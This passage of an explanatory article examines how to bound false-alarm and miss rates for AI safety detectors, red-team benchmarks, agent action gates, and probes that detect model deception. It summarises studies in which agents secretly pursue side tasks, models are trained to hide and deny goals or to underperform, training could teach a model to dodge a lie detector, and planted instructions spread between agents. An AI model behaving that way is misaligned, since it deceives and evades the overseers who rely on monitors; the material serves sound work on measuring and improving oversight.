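All four tests have about a 5% chance of passing a detector whose true rate is 0.1%. The smallest test is adequate if the developer expects a rate far below the limit. If the developer expects a rate of about half the limit, the smallest test is probably a waste of labelling, because it would fail the detector nearly four times in five.

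The company has to choose a row before it starts testing. Suppose it runs the first test, sees one false alarm, and adds 1,747 cases to turn it into the second test. A detector whose true false alarm rate is exactly at the limit can now pass with no false alarms in the first test, or with one there and none in the added cases. This raises its chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%.

### What a clean red-team test shows

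The same mathematics applies to red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful output, if each harmful output counts as an error. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates the upper bound on the error rate for eight published test suites if no harmful outputs were observed. For AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, the bound would be 0.57%, or about one in 174. For the largest suite, which has 2,100 items, it would be 0.14%, or about one in 701.

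Kaur also calculates the chance that a model with a given rate of harmful output would produce none during the test, and calls this the false-certification probability.

| True rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | Below 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

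A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts would therefore have a 59.4% chance of passing AdvBench. The measure's name makes this chance easy to confuse with the share of passing models that are unsafe, which also depends on how common unsafe models are.

Kaur rejects the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. For behaviour that occurs in 1% of answers, 299 prompts are enough to keep the chance of false certification below 5%, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many. Comparing two models takes many more prompts, about 3,679 for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%. A suite that puts a useful upper limit on one model's rate may therefore be too small to show that the next model is better.

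The paper then covers how far a clean result should shift belief between two specific rates. With 520 prompts, a clean result barely favours a rate of 0.05% over 0.1%, because it is only about 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate. For rates of 0.5% and 1%, it is almost 14 times as likely at the lower rate. The shift a regulator should demand depends on how bad each mistake would be. A regulator who initially considers both rates equally likely, and an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, needs a clean result that is 100 times as likely at the lower rate. Reaching that ratio takes 915 prompts when comparing 0.5% with 1%, and 9,204 when comparing 0.05% with 0.1%.

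For very rare harms, the number of prompts needed becomes unmanageable. Kaur assumes that no benchmark will exceed 100,000 independent prompts. For any rate below about one in 72,000, even observing no errors on all 100,000 would not double the odds that the true rate is half that rate rather than the rate itself. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular harm is this rare, since nobody has good measurements for weapons-related harms, but argues that testers would need some other kind of evidence for harms that are.

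Kaur finds that at rates above about 0.13%, a clean result on 520 prompts is stronger evidence than one harmful output. This is correct about the size of the shift, but above about 0.27% both results favour a lower rate. For example, a model with a 1% rate should produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts, and one with a 0.5% rate should produce two or three, so a single harmful output favours the 0.5% rate. Kaur notes this, but a reader who saw only the comparison could wrongly conclude that a clean test can cancel out a discovered failure.

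### Related cases and the counting unit

The rule of three also requires independent cases. When several cases are written from one template, Kaur divides the total number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of cases per template and r is the correlation between them. This is the same factor that multiplied the variance for families of attacks. With 1,000 prompts from 50 templates and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 10.5, so the prompts count as about 95 independent ones. The bound on A's false-alarm rate would then rise from 0.3% to 3.1%.

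Kaur warns that this is only an approximation and recommends a beta-binomial model, which gives each template its own false-alarm rate. For the same test, that model gives a bound of about 1.7%. If every prompt from a template got the same verdict, there would be 50 independent cases and the bound would be 5.8%. With no false alarms on 1,000 prompts, the bound can therefore be anywhere from 0.3% to 5.8%, depending on how strongly verdicts within a template are correlated.

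A test with no false alarms can't show which figure is right, because the correlation describes how false alarms cluster. Under Kaur's reporting template, testers either estimate the correlation from the run or state an upper limit for it. When no errors occur, they can't estimate it from the verdicts alone. The company could check whether the false alarms A raises at a looser threshold come from a few templates, though A might behave differently at the stricter one.

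In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, Zhu and Chang (2026) show how much the upper bound on the false alarm rate depends on the unit counted. They simulated a control policy with 24 components under three levels of demand and tested a method for detecting faulty components. In data without faults, the method raised no false alarms for the 20 components that had enough data. This gives an exact upper bound of 13.9%, within the 20% limit they had set in advance. Counting each combination of component and demand level separately gives no false alarms in 54 combinations and lowers the bound to 5.4%.

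Zhu and Chang used the larger bound for their main claim. The same component can appear at all three demand levels, so the 54 combinations may not be independent. Their main experiment ran almost 3.5 million simulated episodes, but they explicitly refuse to count episodes as independent units. They also limit the claim to the kind of components and conditions they sampled. Four components had too little data to test, so the finding of no errors does not cover them.

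Even a fairly detailed disclosure can leave the unit unclear. Kaur discusses Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal on four of 328 prompts. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card counted only prompts and did not give the number of harmful responses. Readers can calculate an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts, but not for the share of responses, which is closer to what users experience. If none of the 328 prompts had produced a harmful response, the upper bound would have been 0.9% per prompt. Dividing 3 by 1,640 would have given 0.2% per response, but that calculation assumes the five responses to each prompt are independent.

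In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) collected 49 audits of ten honest research projects. Even if none of those audits reached the threshold for suspicion, the false-accusation rate could still be as high as 5.9% if the audits were independent, and about 26% if only the projects were.

### Choosing a detector after seeing the results

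If a company tests ten detectors and reports the one with no false alarms, the rule of three no longer holds. Suppose that all ten have a true false-alarm rate of 0.3%. Each has a 5% chance of a clean result on 1,000 cases, so the chance that at least one has a clean result is 40% if their errors are independent. A bound that allows for a choice among k detectors comes from setting k(1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05:

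p ≈ ln(20k)/n

With one detector this is the rule of three, since ln 20 is 2.996. With ten detectors the numerator is 5.3, and with 100 it is 7.6. The increase is modest, so a company has little reason to hide how many versions it tried. But k has to count every version the company would have reported if it had shown no errors, including versions with different prompts and settings.

No such formula is valid for a test set that the developers have used to fix the detector. If they change the detector after each false alarm and rerun the same conversations until no false alarms remain, they need new conversations to measure the false alarm rate.

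The rule of three still holds even when developers set the threshold from the harmless scores. Suppose that a detector gives continuous scores, and its developers set the threshold just above the highest score among n harmless cases, so that the detector flags none of them. Let s be the score that a proportion p of all harmless cases would exceed. The threshold can fall below s only if all n cases score below s, which has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The true false-alarm rate therefore exceeds 1 − 0.05^(1/n) only 5% of the time. This is the same upper bound that the developers would get if they had fixed the threshold in advance and seen no false alarms.

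The general correction for k choices would be too severe here, because the possible thresholds are ordered and only the highest harmless score matters. On average the true false-alarm rate is 1/(n + 1), or about 0.1% for 1,000 cases. This result doesn't extend to choosing the best of several detectors after setting each threshold this way. The hit rate also depends heavily on a single conversation, because one harmless case with an unusually high score could push the threshold so high that the detector misses much of the harm.

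### Wrong labels, new traffic and attackers

Wrong labels can hide real errors, so a bound on the recorded error rate may be too low for the real one. Suppose a judge model labels the conversations and recognises only half of A's false alarms, labelling the others as harmful. The recorded false-alarm rate would be about half the real one, so observing no errors in 1,000 cases would give a bound of 0.6% instead of 0.3%. In general the bound is about 3/(s·n), where s is the share of real errors that the labels reveal. If nobody has checked what the judge misses, s could be close to zero, and finding no errors would be very weak evidence that the real error rate is low.

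The traffic in use may also differ from the test traffic. Kaur points out that finding no errors on one kind of input places no limit on the error rate for another kind unless something links them. A simple link is a limit, w, on how many times as common any type of case can be in use as in the test. The bound is then at most about 3w/n. Toxicologists wrote a tenth of the harmless conversations in the earlier example. If they write half of them in use, w is 5, and A's bound rises from 0.3% to 1.5%. If the test included no toxicologists, the bound doesn't cover their questions.

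Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of text similarity, prompts within the benchmarks were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This shows that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use. They may still resemble real attacks, as their designers intended, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

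Even a small change in conditions can produce errors where none had been observed. Nazeri and colleagues sampled a model's answers to one fixed prompt at two temperatures, a setting that controls how random the answers are, and found no harmful answers at 0.7 but four at 1.0. In Zhu and Chang's simulation, a separate alarm for changes in the data did not go off in any of the 15 tests at the demand level used to set it up. At the other two levels it went off in 15 of 15 and 14 of 15 tests, although no component was faulty. These were not errors, because the alarm is meant to detect such changes, but a tester who had seen only the first 15 tests would have badly underestimated how often it would go off at the other levels.

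Attackers make the problem worse because they look for the cases a detector misses. A detector that catches all 200 harmful conversations in a test may still have a true miss rate of 1.5%. At that rate, someone who tries 100 independent attacks has a 78% chance of getting at least one through. Real attackers also learn from each failure, so their later attempts may succeed more often than the first.

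For attacks like these, Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial, even if an expert makes 100 attempts, each shaped by the last. If ten separate campaigns of this size all fail to get past a detector, the upper bound on a campaign's success rate is 26%. Treating the 1,000 attempts as independent would give 0.3%.

The strength of the evidence from a failed campaign depends on how often the campaign would have succeeded against a weak system. In one of Kaur's hypothetical examples, a campaign succeeds against 90% of weak systems and 10% of sound ones. A single failure then lowers the odds that the system is weak by a factor of nine. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of sound systems, five failures lower the odds by less than a factor of eight. To estimate the success rate against weak systems, testers would have to run the campaign against a system known to be weak, such as a detector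 with a known flaw. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build models that could serve this purpose, but almost none report how often their campaigns succeed against them.

### Bayesian estimates

Bayesian methods give a probability that the rate is below a certain value, but they need a prior, a description of which rates were plausible before the test. The usual choice is a beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b. After a test with n cases and no errors, they become a and b + n, and the average estimate of the rate is

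a / (a + b + n)

A uniform prior (a = b = 1) treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. After a test with no errors, it gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/(n + 1), almost identical to the rule of three. Jeffreys's prior (a = b = 0.5), another common choice when little is known, puts more weight near 0% and 100% and gives an upper limit of about 1.9/n. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show that shrinking a and b together towards zero can make the upper limit arbitrarily small. They argue that when no events have occurred, priors meant to express ignorance strongly affect the result.

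They prefer a prior based on real knowledge. For the new contrast agent, they took the old agent's risk of 0.15% as the average and assumed a 95% chance that the new agent's risk was below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, the upper limit was 0.11%, compared with 1.8% from the rule of three. If earlier versions of A had suggested an average false-alarm rate of 0.2%, an equivalent prior might have a = 1 and b = 499.

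The table applies each approach to A's result of no false alarms in 1,000 harmless conversations. The last column gives A's precision at a hit rate of 70% and a prevalence of 0.1%. The first row uses the upper limit on the false-alarm rate, and the other rows use the average estimate.

| Approach | Average estimate | 95% upper limit | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule of three | None | 0.30% | 19% |
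| Uniform prior | 0.10% | 0.30% | 41% |
| Jeffreys's prior | 0.05% | 0.19% | 58% |
| Prior from earlier versions | 0.07% | 0.20% | 51% |

Winkler and colleagues object to using an upper bound as a cautious estimate in further calculations. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The probability that she had the disorder was below 2% if the false-positive rate was set to the rule of three's upper bound, but 5.3% if it was set to the average from a prior they had built from medical advice. Using the upper bound was not cautious, because overestimating false positives made the danger to the baby look smaller.

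A company could make the same mistake when judging individual flags. A reviewer who assumed the highest plausible false-alarm rate would believe that only 19% of A's flags were right and might dismiss real attacks. The reviewer should use the average estimate instead. The upper bound is useful when, for example, the company promises harmless users that the false-alarm rate is below some limit, because it then needs a figure that the true rate is unlikely to exceed.

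A prior based on earlier versions of a detector assumes that the new version resembles them, and if the company that sells the detector chooses the prior, it has an incentive to assume so. The exact Clopper–Pearson bound avoids this problem because it needs no prior. Semkow (2023), in *Zero-Class Poisson for Rare-Event Studies*, goes further than Winkler and colleagues and concludes that classical statistics has no acceptable solution for zero counts. That is persuasive for a single best estimate, where the classical answer is zero, but less so for an upper limit, where the Clopper–Pearson bound keeps its guarantee. If the company publishes its counts, readers can calculate both the exact bound and a limit based on a prior.

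Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, suggest a single estimate that needs no prior. When no events have occurred, the estimate is 2/(5n), which is 0.04% for A and close to the average under Jeffreys's prior. They also warn that combining upper bounds compounds their pessimism. If each of the 23 rules in a gate like Beno's had no false matches in 1,000 harmless actions, adding their upper bounds would give 6.9% for the whole gate. But the gate as a whole would also have raised no false alarms in those actions, which gives a bound of 0.3%.

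However, their formula can mislead in a comparison. In one of their examples, 1% of sepsis cases nationally end in a preventable death, and a hospital that has changed its procedures sees none in 50 patients. The formula gives a risk of 0.8%, which they read as a sign that the change reduced the risk. But a hospital whose risk was still 1% would have a 61% chance of seeing no preventable deaths among 50 patients.

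None of these figures is a limit on the number of errors in the next test. Tuyl and colleagues criticise treating three as a 95% limit for the next n trials after no events in the first n. The rule of three gives an upper limit for the underlying rate, but the next count will also vary by chance around that rate. With a uniform prior and a large n, the probability of at least one false alarm in the next n cases is 1/2, the probability of at least two is 1/4, and it continues to halve with each additional false alarm. The chance of three or fewer is therefore 93.75%, just short of 95%, so Tuyl and colleagues suggest a "Rule of Four" for future counts. After no false alarms in 1,000 conversations, the company should be prepared for as many as four in the next 1,000.

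## Tests of classifiers on labelled harmful and harmless cases

In a controlled test, researchers run a detector on cases already labelled harmful or harmless. The hit rate and false-alarm rate depend on who chose the harmful cases, who chose the harmless ones, and how the researchers set the threshold. Beno documents all three unusually well in a test of gates for coding agents.

### A gate for coding agents

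Customers' actions are private, so Beno had GPT-6 write 2,643 artificial ones, such as shell commands, file edits and messages to colleagues. Before running any model, Beno set aside and sealed 44 of the 106 families of related actions, with 1,108 actions between them. The main results pair each of these actions with each of 23 rules about actions that the gate should block or ask about, giving 25,484 pairs. The rule applied in 1,610 pairs and did not apply in 23,501. The labels for the other 373 were unknown or excluded.

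Each model received two versions of the rules. The short version defined each rule in one sentence. The long version added examples of actions that each rule covers and of similar actions that it does not. The threshold was 0.5 for both. The table gives the results for Jev 1.14, which Beno's company later chose for its product.

| | Short rules | Long rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hit rate per rule | 89.3% | 98.2% |
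| False-alarm rate per rule | 2.49% | 0.83% |
| J per rule | 0.868 | 0.974 |
| Hazardous actions with no correct match | 3.1% | 1.3% |
| Harmless actions interrupted | 30.6% | 4.8% |

Both rates improved at the same threshold, so the long rules did more than make the model flag more readily. The hit rate rose by 5.5 to 26.1 points on all 23 models in this comparison, and the false-alarm rate fell on 21 of them.

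One possible explanation was that the models only looked for the commands named in the examples. To check this, Beno replaced the names of commands, tools and files with general descriptions. The hit rates of the ten strongest models tested changed by half a point or less, while six weaker models lost 2 to 10 points. The strong models seem to have learned where each rule's boundary lies, although the examples still contained words that could give away the answer, such as "push".

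### From one rule to a whole action

The gate interrupts the user if even one of its 23 rules wrongly matches a harmless action. If each rule had a 2.49% error rate and the errors were independent, the gate would have interrupted about 44% of the 252 harmless actions. With the short rules, it interrupted 77 (30.6%). One reason could be that errors cluster, since a harmless command that looks dangerous may match several rules but interrupts the user only once. At 2.49% per rule, the rules would have produced about 144 wrong matches across the 252 actions, an average of nearly two per interruption.

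The other possible reason is that 2.49% is the wrong rate for harmless actions. It is an average over all 23,501 combinations in which a rule did not apply, and only 5,796 of those (252 × 23) involve harmless actions. Most of the others involve hazardous actions that broke a different rule. If the rate on harmless actions were only 1.6%, independent errors alone would produce the 30.6%. The published totals do not separate the two explanations, so the comparison with 44% is only a rough guide to how much the errors cluster.

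With the long rules, wrong matches per rule fell to a third of their former rate, while interruptions fell to less than a sixth of theirs, with 12 of the 252 actions interrupted. If errors had occurred independently at 0.83% per rule, they would have interrupted 17% of harmless actions. Many of the remaining errors were probably on hazardous actions, where a wrong match matters less because the gate should stop the action anyway.

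Measuring false alarms per rule can also rank models differently from measuring them per action. Liquid d1-ultra had the lowest false-alarm rate per rule of any model, at 0.23%, but it interrupted 15 harmless actions, while Jev interrupted 12. That gap is too small to show which model is better. Beno advises companies to measure interruptions per action.

The miss rate is lower when counted by action than by individual match. With the short rules, Jev missed 10.7% of the individual matches, but only 3.1% of the 768 hazardous actions had no correct match, because each action broke about two rules on average. Per action, Jev had a hit rate of 96.9% and a false-alarm rate of 30.6% with the short rules, for a J of 0.66. With the long rules, the hit rate was 98.7% and the false-alarm rate was 4.8%, for a J of 0.94.

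Interruptions fell by 25.8 points, and resampling whole families gave an interval of 13.2 to 40.8. If the 252 actions had been independent, the margin of error would have been 5 to 7 points, about half as wide. Beno also tested the rules on 320 actions from 16 new scenarios. Jev's hit rate rose from 84.6% to 95.6%, and its interruptions fell from 15 to 4 of 60 harmless actions. Jev still improved, but its hit rate was lower than in the main test. Beno treats this result as exploratory because an earlier comparison had used the same scenarios.

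### Model-written labels and a vendor's test

Beno works for Agent Approve, which makes the gate and benefits if the gate looks effective. The data, rule texts and test software are public, so other researchers can check the figures.

The labels are harder to check. GPT-6 labelled the actions as it wrote them, and Claude Opus 5.5 relabelled them from a written rulebook without seeing GPT-6's answers. The two agreed on 99.9% of labels. But both models also wrote the examples in the long rules, with access to the rulebook, so the long rules showed the tested models where the labellers had drawn the line. Beno accepts that some "misses" under the short rules may be reasonable, narrower readings of a vague sentence.

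Part of the rise from 89.3% to 98.2% is therefore better agreement with the rulebook, and the test cannot show how much is better recognition of danger. A company that wants its own rules enforced would value both. But high agreement between two models does not mean people would agree with them. People had reviewed only the development cases before the test, and one reviewer checked one model's misses afterwards.

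Label errors matter most when the false-alarm rate is very low. If one label in 1,000 were wrong, about 24 of the 23,501 harmless combinations would be mislabelled, compared with about 54 false alarms in total for Liquid d1-ultra.

The test also cannot establish how often the gate would be right in real use. Three-quarters of the actions with a clear status were hazardous, a far higher share than in ordinary work. If one action in 1,000 were hazardous, Jev's rates with the long rules would mean about 48 needless interruptions for each hazard caught. The real number could be much lower, because GPT-6 wrote many of the harmless actions to resemble hazards. Beno says the figures do not estimate the burden on real users.

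### Fixing the false-alarm rate first

Other researchers first choose an acceptable false-alarm rate, then measure how much harm the detector catches. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of several classifiers so that each flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Their harmful set was about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of these red-teamers had contributed to the classifiers' training data.

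At this setting, about 1.4% of the attacks got past the best single probe, which used activity from every layer of the model. Combining a probe with a small language-model classifier worked better than either alone. The researchers chose each combination's weights using the same attacks they tested it on, which favours the combinations, but equal weights did almost as well. If the 7,000 attacks were independent, chance would move the 1.4% by only about 0.3 points, but the true uncertainty is larger because one red-teamer's attempts tend to resemble each other.

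The 0.1% counts every flag, including any correct ones, so it slightly overestimates the false-alarm rate on WildChat. More seriously, the rate does not carry over to other traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set both an older system and a newer one to a 0.1% flag rate on WildChat, but on Anthropic's own traffic the older system refused 0.073% of queries, nearly twice the newer one's 0.038%. At the same WildChat setting, the probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the language-model classifiers did.

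The final system refused 0.05% of production queries in a trial that ran from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. An earlier generation, described in 2025, refused 0.38%. These figures include correct refusals, so the final system's false-alarm rate is at most about 0.05%. The trial's hit rate is unknown because nobody knows how many harmful requests the system let through.

A fixed collection of attacks cannot show how well a detector works against people who adapt to it, so Cunningham and colleagues also had red-teamers attack the live systems. They found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the final system, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the older one. The rate per attempt is almost four times lower, but the evidence is weak, because a result this favourable to the final system would occur about 15% of the time if the two systems were equally vulnerable. The 15% figure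 also assumes that attempts are independent, although red-teamers learn from their failures.

### Ordinary traffic and difficult harmless cases

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports separate false-alarm rates for different kinds of harmless prompts. Its classifiers are designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers chose each threshold to minimise a weighted average of error rates on a validation set. The weights were 50 for the false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts, 5 for the miss rate, and 2 for the false-alarm rate on difficult harmless prompts. One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts therefore counted as much as ten extra points of misses. The researchers justify this weighting on the grounds that real attacks are rare.

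The difficult prompts are harmless questions about security, such as a request to explain a famous data breach. The table compares the probe the researchers selected, one of the probes they did not select, and a prompted language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash).

| | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Another probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| Ordinary long prompts flagged | 1.2% | 0.7% | 82.1% |
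| Difficult harmless prompts flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% | 6.0% |
| Difficult harmless conversations flagged | 11.5% | 19.7% | 9.8% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% | 9.5% |

The selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed the same share of short attacks, so the choice between them depends on their false alarms. Flash raised fewer than the probe on ordinary prompts but about twice as many on difficult ones, a difference that a single false-alarm rate would hide. Most programmers would be better off with Flash, while a security professional would get fewer false alarms from the probe.

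The third detector looks acceptable except on long prompts, most of which it flagged. These were coding questions with whole software projects attached, and they averaged more than 900,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The validation set contained no such prompts, so the threshold was set without them. The researchers would have missed the problem if they had not tested long prompts separately.

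The paper gives no error bars for these rates and describes the error bars on its overall scores as wide. All the published rates for difficult conversations are consistent with a set of 61 conversations, of which the selected probe would have flagged 7 and Flash 12. A Wilson interval for 7 of 61 runs from 6% to 22%. Even if Flash had flagged all seven of the probe's conversations and five more, the exact McNemar test would give a p-value of 0.06, so the advantage on these conversations could be due to chance.

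The selected probe missed 42.5% of a further set of attacks from automated red-teaming, about five times its 8.6% miss rate on ordinary short attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.7% of the red-teaming attacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* states that its methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt. The 8.6% rate is therefore a poor guide to how the probe would perform against a determined attacker.

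### Does a monitor beat the model's own refusals?

A model refuses some harmful requests without any monitor, so a monitor is useful only if it catches ones the model doesn't refuse. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) treated each refusal as a flag and compared these flags from 15 open models with those from monitors that read the models' internal activity.

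The researchers used 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless prompts, all worded misleadingly, so that some harmful requests sounded respectable and some harmless ones sounded alarming. For each model, they set every monitor's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many harmless prompts as the model had refused. The median false-alarm rate was 4.5%, or about 24 of the harmless prompts. The table gives the median share of harmful prompts that each method caught.

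| Method | Harmful prompts caught |
| --- | --- |
| Latent Guard, reading at the end of the request | 23% |
| Classifier based on word frequencies | 24% |
| Linear probe, reading at the end of the request | 32% |
| The model's own refusals | 32% |
| Classifier based on sentence meaning | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 40% |
| Latent Guard, reading just before the reply | 44% |

Latent Guard is a published monitor that compares a model's internal activity on a prompt with the averages for known harmful and harmless prompts. At the end of the request, it caught fewer harmful prompts than the models' own refusals did in 13 of the 15 models, and more in none. The best probe reading at that point caught 36% of harmful prompts but did not beat the refusals consistently across models. On familiar prompts, the monitors had separated harmful from harmless almost perfectly, with areas under the ROC curve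 of at least 0.998.

The version of Latent Guard in the last row did better than the model's own refusals in 12 models and worse in none. This seems to contradict the paper's title, but the title's word "faithful" covers only monitors that judge the request itself. Mishra and colleagues argue that this one mostly detects the model's decision to refuse. They took prompts that one model refused and another answered, and measured how closely each monitor followed its own model. A score that ignores which model it came from would get 0 on this measure, and a model's own probability of starting its reply with a refusal gets about 0.49. This monitor got 0.42. Such a monitor would be little help with a harmful request that the model was fully willing to answer, which is when the company most needs one.

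The figure for refusals is probably too low as well. The researchers counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. In an audit of 135 replies to harmful prompts, all counted as answers under this rule, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised replies, or refusals in different words. Some of the monitor's apparent gain over the model is therefore due to the phrase list undercounting refusals.

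The result also depends on which harmless prompts are used to set the threshold. When Mishra and colleagues set it using only the 236 ordinary instructions that contained an alarming word or two, probes trained on 2,000 examples of each class outperformed the models' refusals by 47 to 57 points. But at that threshold, one probe flagged 59% of the other harmless prompts, which imitated the style of an attack, while the models had refused about 4% of them. The probes had learned to ignore alarming words, but they raised false alarms for a different group of harmless users.

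The paper's intervals allow for uncertainty in the threshold, because the researchers reset it on every resampled set. But they resample prompts individually, and some are probably rewordings of the same request, so the intervals may be too narrow.

### Detectors that accuse a model of lying or sabotage

Some false alarms wrongly flag the AI system rather than the user. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 labelled transcripts to recognise statements that a model believes to be false. They then tested the probes on AI agents doing ordinary computer tasks. Some of the agents also had secret instructions to pursue a second task. An agent's steps counted as harmful from the moment it began the secret task, while its earlier steps and every step of the honest runs counted as harmless. Another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, decided which steps served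 the secret task.

After each of the agent's steps, the researchers inserted a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for, and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no". They set each threshold at the 99th percentile of the harmless scores, which fixes the false-alarm rate at 1%. When the agent was Qwen3.5-397B, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than Kimi K3, a language model that read the agent's actions. The advantage looked much smaller when measured by the area under the ROC curve. On SHADE-Arena, one of the two benchmarks, that area was 98.7% for the best probe and 97.7% for the strongest monitor that read only actions.

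The researchers set the thresholds on the same steps they used for the test, so the 1% false alarm rate applies only to these runs and could be higher on new kinds of honest work. The rate is also per step, so an honest run of 50 steps would have about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors were independent. In the longer runs of the other benchmark, BashArena, general questions produced false alarms, so the researchers asked specifically about a hidden side task. A company that did not know what kind of misbehaviour to expect might choose a less suitable question.

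Wrong labels could bias this test against the probes. If Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled some sabotage steps as harmless, the probes' high scores on those steps would raise the threshold and lower the measured hit rate. The researchers estimate that 0.74% of the training labels are wrong, with an interval of 0.57% to 0.99%. A similar error rate among the harmless test steps would be large relative to a 1% false-alarm limit.

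A second test used models that researchers had trained to have a secret goal and to deny it. In one comparison, two models denied having the same goal, but only one was lying. A probe caught 94% of the lies with a false-alarm rate of 3%, which was among its best results. Across eight such models, the probe's area under the ROC curve was above 90% for five, 83% and 81% for two others, and 63% for the last. A simpler method, which compared the probabilities that the model gave to admitting and denying a lie, did about as well. Its median area was 91.3%, against 90.8% for the probe.

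Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the label may be wrong in the worst case, a model trained to underperform in mathematics. The model may not believe that it has the goal when someone asks, so its denial may not be a lie. They support this by showing that the area rises to 93% when the conversation contains an example of the hidden behaviour. But someone could use the same argument to excuse almost any miss, because nobody can observe a model's beliefs directly. They could also use it to excuse false alarms, which the paper names as a possible obstacle to practical use.

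### When a false alarm penalises an honest answer

A lie detector can also change how a model behaves if developers use its results in training. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) studied a method that trains models on pairs of answers, one honest and one deceptive. A careful, expensive reviewer judges the answers that the detector flags, and a cheap reviewer, who tends to prefer convincing lies, judges the others. In this version, a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary careful review.

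A cheaper version has no careful reviewer. Every flagged answer simply gets a reward of −1, whether it is honest or not. An honest answer that the detector does not flag gets 1, and a lie that it misses gets 2. The chance that training favours the honest answer in a pair is

e^(honest reward) / [e^(honest reward) + e^(deceptive reward)]

When the detector misses a lie, training has a 27% chance of favouring the honest answer paired with it if the detector does not flag that answer, but only a 5% chance if the detector wrongly flags it. If the detector catches 90% of lies and its errors on the two answers are independent, raising the false-alarm rate from 3% to 30% would cut the share of pairs in which training favours honesty from 81% to 71%.

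The researchers set the hit rate at levels from 60% to 99% and measured the false-alarm rate at each. At a hit rate of 90%, the false-alarm rate stayed below 3% for all models above one billion parameters if the detector had been trained on the same kind of conversation. It exceeded 30% for the Qwen models when the detector had been trained on a different dataset. It also rose sharply when the detector had been trained on other writers' answers but had to judge answers from the model in training. For one model of eight billion parameters, the detector flagged more than half the honest answers at high hit rates.

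In the experiments, the cheap version did not produce more undetected lies than the standard one, even with false-alarm rates of up to about 50%. The reward formula helps to explain this, since training would still favour the honest answer in about 69% of pairs with a hit rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 50%. But a model could, without telling more lies, learn to avoid the kinds of honest answers that the detector tends to flag. The number of undetected lies would not show this. The researchers did not measure how training affected the model's wider abilities. They repeated the main experiments with three random starting points, but did not do so for every variant or for the largest model.

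### A published rate that was wrong

Readers usually have to trust that researchers calculated hit and false-alarm rates correctly. Xiao (2026) recalculated both in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* for DonkeyRail, a public classifier meant to stop planted instructions from spreading between AI agents. DonkeyRail flags an agent's email reply if its wording is too close to the records the agent has read. At a threshold of 0.5, the published false-alarm rate for one version of the classifier was 50%, but a direct count found that it had flagged 23 of 1,500 harmless replies, or 1.5%.

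The mistake came from the way the software read the ROC curve. This version of the classifier makes a single yes-or-no split, so it gives only two scores, one high and one low. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags the 23 replies with the high score. But no reply scores exactly 0.5, so the software drew a straight line between the two nearest points on the curve. The false-alarm rate is 1.5% at the high score and 100% at the low score, where the classifier flags everything. The rate about halfway along the line is 50%, which the classifier does not have at any threshold.

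The hit rate was 99.7%, so the correct J is 0.98, but the published false-alarm rate would give about 0.50. The same error affected all 21 published versions of the classifier, though the effect was sometimes small. For the main version, the published false-alarm rate was 2.16% and the correct rate is 1.93%. The area under the ROC curve was correct for every version, so it did not reveal the error.

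A reader could have spotted the error by multiplying the published false-alarm rate, 0.500036, by the 1,500 harmless replies. The result is 750.05, but the number of false alarms must be a whole number. Readers can make this check only if researchers publish the number of harmless cases and give the rate to enough decimal places.

### New kinds of harmless traffic

Even the corrected rates were little guide to how the classifier would perform elsewhere. Xiao built a new test that counted a reply as harmful if it passed a planted instruction on to two later agents and both followed it. The instruction was only to do a sum, so the test could not do any damage. The harmless set was 192 replies to legitimate requests, and half of those requests asked the agent to quote a record or reuse it as a template.

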